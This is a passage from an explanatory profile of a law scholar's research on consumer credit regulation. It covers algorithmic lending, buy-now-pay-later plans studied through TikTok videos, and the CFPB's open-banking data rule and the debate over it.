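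Any gains for risky borrowers may not last. The American lender Prosper gradually excluded subprime borrowers, and Aggarwal saw signs of a similar change in Britain. By 2023 Zopa, which had helped to pioneer algorithmic credit scoring there, required personal loan applicants to have a visible credit history, so it would have rejected Volodymyr. She suggested that low interest rates and light regulation may have done more than technology to widen access initially.

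She acknowledged that this evidence could prove little. Most of the studies came from the US or developing countries, many covered good economic times, and several compared racial groups rather than income groups. They usually examined the lender's decision but not what happened to the borrower afterwards. She knew of no study that used machine learning or alternative data to assess affordability. She wrote that researchers would need to follow British borrowers at different levels of income and wealth over many years to find out who gains.

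### Rules for lenders, and help other than loans

Aggarwal's policy proposals depended on what that research would show. If the main harm turned out to be unaffordable lending to poor people, she favoured stricter affordability rules. British lenders had to assess affordability, but the law did not define how likely repayment without hardship had to be, or specifically require them to refuse a loan that failed the assessment. She suggested requiring lenders to show that a loan was very likely to be affordable even if the borrower's circumstances worsened. The rules could also cover more lenders, and regulators could lower the cap on interest rates. She acknowledged that such measures might push some people towards illegal lenders.

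In her thesis, Aggarwal was more wary of restricting data than in the 2021 article. A ban might lead lenders to refuse whole groups they suspected were risky, so she preferred to regulate how lenders used the data they had. The article focused mainly on privacy and the thesis on inequality, so the two positions are compatible, but a regulator would still have to choose between them.

If the main effect was instead cheaper credit for the well-off, affordability rules would not help. She suggested expanding non-profit lending and requiring commercial lenders to subsidise loans to poorer customers. She thought the case for asking this of banks was stronger because they already benefit from state-backed deposit insurance and access to central bank money. But even an interest-free loan is no use to someone like Boris, so she also called for better welfare benefits, help with saving, and investment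 in skills and wages.

### The SCHUFA ruling and the UK's 2025 Act

The law on automated decisions has changed since she submitted the thesis. The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Aggarwal worried that a literal reading would exempt any credit decision in which a person took part. She noted that the EU's Court of Justice was about to consider the question in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after a negative assessment from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

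The Court ruled against SCHUFA in December 2023, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain how the score worked. The ruling closes much of the loophole that worried Aggarwal, but it does not entitle anyone to a loan. British courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it.

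The UK has meanwhile loosened its rules on fully automated decisions. Under the earlier law, a lender could make one only if it was necessary for a contract, if other legislation authorised it, or if the applicant gave explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms rely on most ordinary legal grounds for using data, unless the decision involves sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about the decision and allow them to challenge it and ask for human intervention.

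One of the grounds now available is the firm's "legitimate interests", which Aggarwal thought lenders already interpreted very broadly. Much of the Act's protection also depends on individuals using their rights, which she had argued poorer borrowers were the least likely to do. The Act does deal with her concern about the word "solely". A decision now counts as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so a lender cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

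## What has she done at Harvard, UCLA and Miami, and has her view of regulation changed?

Aggarwal moved into American academia before she finished her doctorate, and much of her research since has been about American consumer finance. At UCLA she and two colleagues proposed that regulators study TikTok videos for early signs of trouble in new credit markets. At Miami she argued that regulators should worry less about how lenders obtain personal data and more about what they do with it. In 2021 she had wanted to ban some kinds of data from credit scoring, so her view has changed, although she distrusted consent as a safeguard both times.

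Before UCLA, Aggarwal held a fellowship in technology and human rights at Harvard's Carr Center, according to the University of Miami. By October 2022, when Aggarwal, Kaye and Odinet (2022) published a short summary of their TikTok research, she was a postdoctoral research fellow at UCLA School of Law, though she did not submit her thesis until early 2023. She was also a lecturer there, and The Regulatory Review's *Going for Broke on TikTok* places her at UCLA's Institute for Technology, Law and Policy. She went straight from UCLA to the University of Miami as an associate professor. She has also held research positions at Yale and at Queen Mary University of London.

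### Why would a regulator watch TikTok?

Buy now, pay later is short-term credit that splits a purchase into a few instalments, usually without interest. In a common online version, someone buying a $100 jacket pays $25 at the checkout, then $25 every two weeks for six weeks. The shop typically pays the lender 3 to 6 percent of the price, because customers tend to buy more when they can spread the cost.

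Late fees can make this credit expensive. The Swedish lender Klarna advertised that it never charged interest on these plans, but disclosed a $7 fee for missed payments in smaller print on its website. On the $100 jacket, one fee is equivalent to interest of about 120 percent a year, because the customer owes an average of only $50 for six weeks.

The CFPB, the US federal regulator of consumer finance, monitors markets, examines companies and takes enforcement action against those that break the law. It learns about problems partly from a database of consumer complaints and from formal requests for information, which can take months or even a year. Aggarwal wrote an essay in the Arizona State Law Journal, *#Fintok and Financial Regulation*, with Kaye, who studies digital media, and Odinet, a law professor. It argued that the CFPB's system can miss young borrowers, who may be more likely to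 post a video about a bad experience than to file a complaint.

TikTok videos are public, so a regulator can watch them without new legal powers. The authors wanted regulators to use them as a source of leads. If many people were joking about the same fee, for instance, officials could ask lenders about it or look for it in their next examination.

### What 175 videos showed

In February 2022 the authors searched TikTok for "#Klarna" and saved the first 300 videos, excluding any not in English. Two of them watched a random 20 and agreed on what to record: the creator's country, the products, the type of video and the attitude towards the credit. They then classified a second random 20 to test whether they were consistent, and kept going until further videos added nothing new. The final sample was 175 videos, about 72 from the UK and 59 from the US.

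They reported consistency scores of 0.83 out of 1 for the type of video and 0.76 for attitude. These scores are only moderately reassuring, because the test was small and the statistic, Cronbach's alpha, was designed for numerical scales rather than categories such as "meme".

About 110 of the videos were memes. Another 30 promoted products or the credit itself, 21 gave advice or warnings, and 14 showed or discussed purchases. In one meme, the creator had split $1,500 of shopping into "easy" payments that had become hard to make. Others carried hashtags such as #missedpayment and #brokebuthappy. Klarna sometimes commented from its own account, encouraging people to use its products.

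A small group of memes showed people planning not to repay. One tip was to use a prepaid card with only enough money for the first instalment, so that the lender could not collect the rest. The authors called this strategic default, meaning the borrower chooses not to pay.

They described both findings as tentative and did not report how many videos mentioned missed payments or strategic default. Their figures on attitude are also of limited use. They classed 117 videos as mixed, 30 as negative and 28 as positive, but "mixed" included videos that expressed no clear attitude.

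The sample also has biases that more videos would not remove. TikTok favours popular, funny material, and creators add the names of well-known lenders to attract viewers, so a video tagged #Klarna may be about another company. People who are ashamed of their debts may post nothing. Aggarwal and her co-authors argued that the videos must reflect some real experience, since getting into debt is a costly way to become popular, but people can joke about debts they don't have.

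Surveys are better for estimating how common late payment is. The essay cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 15 percent of people who had used this credit in the previous year had paid late. The videos are more useful for discovering things that survey questions would not have covered, such as the prepaid card trick.

The authors coded the videos by hand because memes often reuse sound from other videos and make little sense without that context. They suggested that regulators could later use software to track hashtags continuously. AI models can now process video, sound and text together, which makes such tracking easier but doesn't correct the biases in what people post.

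Such monitoring also raises a privacy problem, since people joking with their followers may not expect a financial regulator to be watching. The authors did not name creators or make permanent public copies of their videos, and they wanted regulators to take similar care.

### Buy now, pay later since the essay

When the authors wrote, these four-payment plans fell outside the Truth in Lending Act, the main US law on disclosing the cost of credit. The Act generally covers loans that carry a finance charge or have more than four instalments. The authors suggested that fees for late payment could count as a finance charge if lenders collected them routinely, because the exemption for late fees covers only unanticipated late payments.

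According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the plans still came under most other federal consumer credit laws, including those on discrimination, debt collection and credit reporting, although lenders had caused confusion by describing them as payment services. The Regulatory Review went too far when it took the essay to mean that the CFPB could not regulate this credit directly.

In May 2024 the CFPB issued an interpretive rule that treated many of these lenders like credit card companies. They would have had to investigate disputes and give refunds for returned goods. Refunds were a problem in the TikTok sample too, where one woman complained that Klarna was still demanding payment for clothes she had sent back. The CFPB withdrew the rule in May 2025.

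The UK has gone further. Since 15 July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority has regulated interest-free instalment credit from third-party lenders. These lenders have to check that customers can afford the repayments, give them clear information and support those who get into difficulty. Customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Shops that offer their own interest-free instalments remain exempt.

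### The CFPB's rule on financial data

At Miami, Aggarwal turned to open banking, which lets customers send their financial data from one company to another. Someone who has never had a credit card could use it to show a lender several years of rent payments. In 2024 the CFPB issued the Personal Financial Data Rights Rule, which would require banks and card issuers to transfer a customer's data to another provider on request, free of charge (Mondaq, *CFPB Finalizes Personal Financial Data Rights Rule*).

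The news site The Record reported that the rule also let companies receiving the data use it only for purposes the customer had requested. The CFPB also wanted to end "screen scraping", in which customers give another company their bank passwords so that it can log in and copy their data.

Several of these limits resemble data protection law. The recipient needed the customer's consent, which the customer had to renew at least once a year. It could collect only what was reasonably necessary for the service, a principle called data minimisation. If the customer withdrew consent, it generally had to stop using the data and delete them.

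Aggarwal criticised this approach in "Locating Consumer Financial Regulation", published in the Cardozo Law Review in 2025. She thought regulators should not rely too heavily on any of these tools.

She had much the same doubts about consent as in 2021, because people cannot foresee what a company will infer from their data. A right to deletion has a similar weakness, since it helps only people who notice a problem and act on it. By then a lender may already have used the data to set the price of a loan.

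She objects to data minimisation because it requires someone to decide in advance which data a company should have. The same bank records can get one borrower a cheaper loan and another a more expensive one, and often nobody can tell which before the lender uses them. A limit on collection therefore prevents good uses along with bad ones.

She wanted regulators to let data move securely between companies and to control what happens afterwards. They could do this through rules on financial products, such as a cap on interest rates; on how firms treat customers, such as a duty to check affordability; and on firms' financial soundness. She also wanted regulators to judge whether customers end up with better loans, as well as whether lenders follow a fair procedure.

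### One borrower under both approaches

Suppose a woman applies for a $1,000 loan to repair her car and lets the lender see her bank transactions. The transactions show she has a $500 payday loan, which costs her $75 every two weeks without reducing the debt. The lender could offer to replace it with a loan at 30 percent a year, which would cost about $6 in interest for the first two weeks. Or it could conclude she is desperate and offer her another very expensive loan. This example and its figures are not from the article.

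The 2024 rule would treat these two offers alike. She shared her data to get a car repair loan, so the lender could not use that data to sell her a different product unless she asked for that separately. If she ignores the request for permission, she keeps paying $75, and if she agrees without reading it, she may get the expensive offer.

Under Aggarwal's approach, the lender could use the data to make the cheap offer without separate permission. The regulator would try to stop the expensive offer by capping its price or making the lender show that the woman could afford it.

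This approach depends much more on the regulator. Officials can fairly easily check whether a lender holds a forbidden kind of data, but they have to study its models and loans to find out whether it exploits people. If they lack the staff or political support to do so, lenders will have the data and borrowers will have little protection.

### What if collecting the data is itself the harm?

The strongest objection to regulating only the use of data is that collection can do harm by itself. People who know that a lender could someday read all their bank records may hesitate to donate to a political cause or pay for therapy, even if no lender ever looks. A regulator that waits for a harmful use cannot undo this. In 2024, Aggarwal discussed *The Privacy Fallacy*, a book by the privacy scholar Ignacio Cofone in which she found a version of this view. She agreed with much of Cofone's criticism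 of consent but disagreed about treating every inference from personal data as a harm.

She replied that people can also lose autonomy when lenders know too little about them. About 49 million Americans have no credit file or one with too little information, which makes it harder for them to borrow on good terms. A loan based on other data could help some of them pay for housing or education. She thought such benefits could often outweigh the harm of processing the data, and that a strict precautionary approach would leave consumers with less autonomy overall.

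Her reply is most convincing when the person who gives up the data also gets the better loan. It is weaker when the data count against the borrower, who then loses privacy and pays more. Aggarwal accepted this consequence, writing in the 2025 article that benefits to some consumers could conceivably outweigh harm to others. But she had warned in her thesis that riskier borrowers tend to be poorer, so adding up the gains and losses could hide a transfer from poor to rich. She also asked whether the two kinds of autonomy can be measured against each other, but did not settle the question.

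### The rule in 2026

The CFPB published the final rule in November 2024, and the largest institutions were supposed to comply from April 2026. A federal court suspended the deadlines in 2025, according to the Southwest Public Policy Institute, an advocacy group that opposes the rule. In August 2025 the CFPB formally began to reconsider the rule, according to a comment letter from the research organisation FinRegLab.

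A year later, on 5 August 2026, Berry reported in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026) that the Trump administration was reviewing a proposed replacement, which the CFPB would soon release. The main dispute was over whether banks could charge other companies for access to customers' data. The CFPB was moving to lift the ban on such fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). On 14 August, Berry reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) that experts expected either banks or fintech firms to sue, depending on the details of the fees.

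Fees matter for Aggarwal's argument because she wants data to move easily. If a bank charged $5 to send a customer's records, a lender might pay it for a $10,000 loan but not for a $200 one. People who need small loans could then lose the benefit of open banking, even if the CFPB removed the privacy limits she criticised.

### Did she change her mind?

In her 2021 article, Aggarwal wrote that lenders' growing use of personal data, combined with weak legal remedies, posed "a significant threat to consumer privacy and autonomy". In 2025 she wanted regulators to "facilitate the secure flow of consumer data".

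Some of the difference comes from the subject. In the 2021 article, she asked how to fill the gaps in Britain's general data protection law. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and in the 2025 article she asked whether its financial regulator should copy that model. A person can reasonably want to repair such a system in one country and advise another country against building it.

Her earlier and later views also have much in common. In both articles she doubted that individuals could protect themselves through consent and wanted financial regulators to take responsibility instead. In 2025 she warned against relying *too heavily* on limits to data, so she did not rule out every ban.

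The difference between the two countries does not fully explain the change in her view. In 2021 she gave the long-term harm of surveillance more weight than the autonomy a loan can bring. By 2024 she thought the benefits of using data could often outweigh the harm of processing it. This judgement about what matters in people's lives does not depend on which country's law applies.

Her preferred remedy also changed. She proposed a ban in 2021, but later argued that nobody can reliably separate helpful data from harmful data in advance. That argument would weaken the case for her ban in both Britain and America.

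Her view began to change before she moved to Miami. In her 2023 thesis, she already preferred to regulate lenders' use of data. The change also brought her closer to her 2018 blog post, in which she had warned against reading data protection law so strictly that it would block useful credit scoring. But in 2025 she was much less confident than in 2018 that lenders would treat customers well under broad principles.

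### Other work at Miami

Aggarwal and the law professor Rory Van Loo wrote "Amazon's Pricing Paradox" (2024), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology. It challenges the common assumption in competition law debates that Amazon's prices are low. The University of Miami's *Focus on Faculty* (2025) also lists her chapter on AI, fintech and financial privacy in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024).

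In 2024 she created the Law and Finance Workshop, which she runs with her Miami colleagues Caroline Bradley and George Georgiev. Scholars present unfinished papers in one-hour monthly meetings on Zoom. She told the University of Miami that meeting online costs less than a conference and lets authors get comments earlier and more often. She also hoped the workshop would help junior scholars find mentors.

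In the same interview, published in November 2025, she said that rapid technological change and political volatility can make legal scholarship "less relevant, even obsolete" more quickly. The workshop reduces this risk by scheduling papers soon after selecting them. She expected progress in AI to make selection harder, but was confident in the current process.

Her own article on the CFPB's 2024 rule had already run into this problem, because it appeared in 2025, the year the CFPB began to reconsider the rule. The details of the rule may soon be mainly of historical interest, but whoever writes its replacement still has to decide whether to restrict what data lenders can collect or how they can use it.
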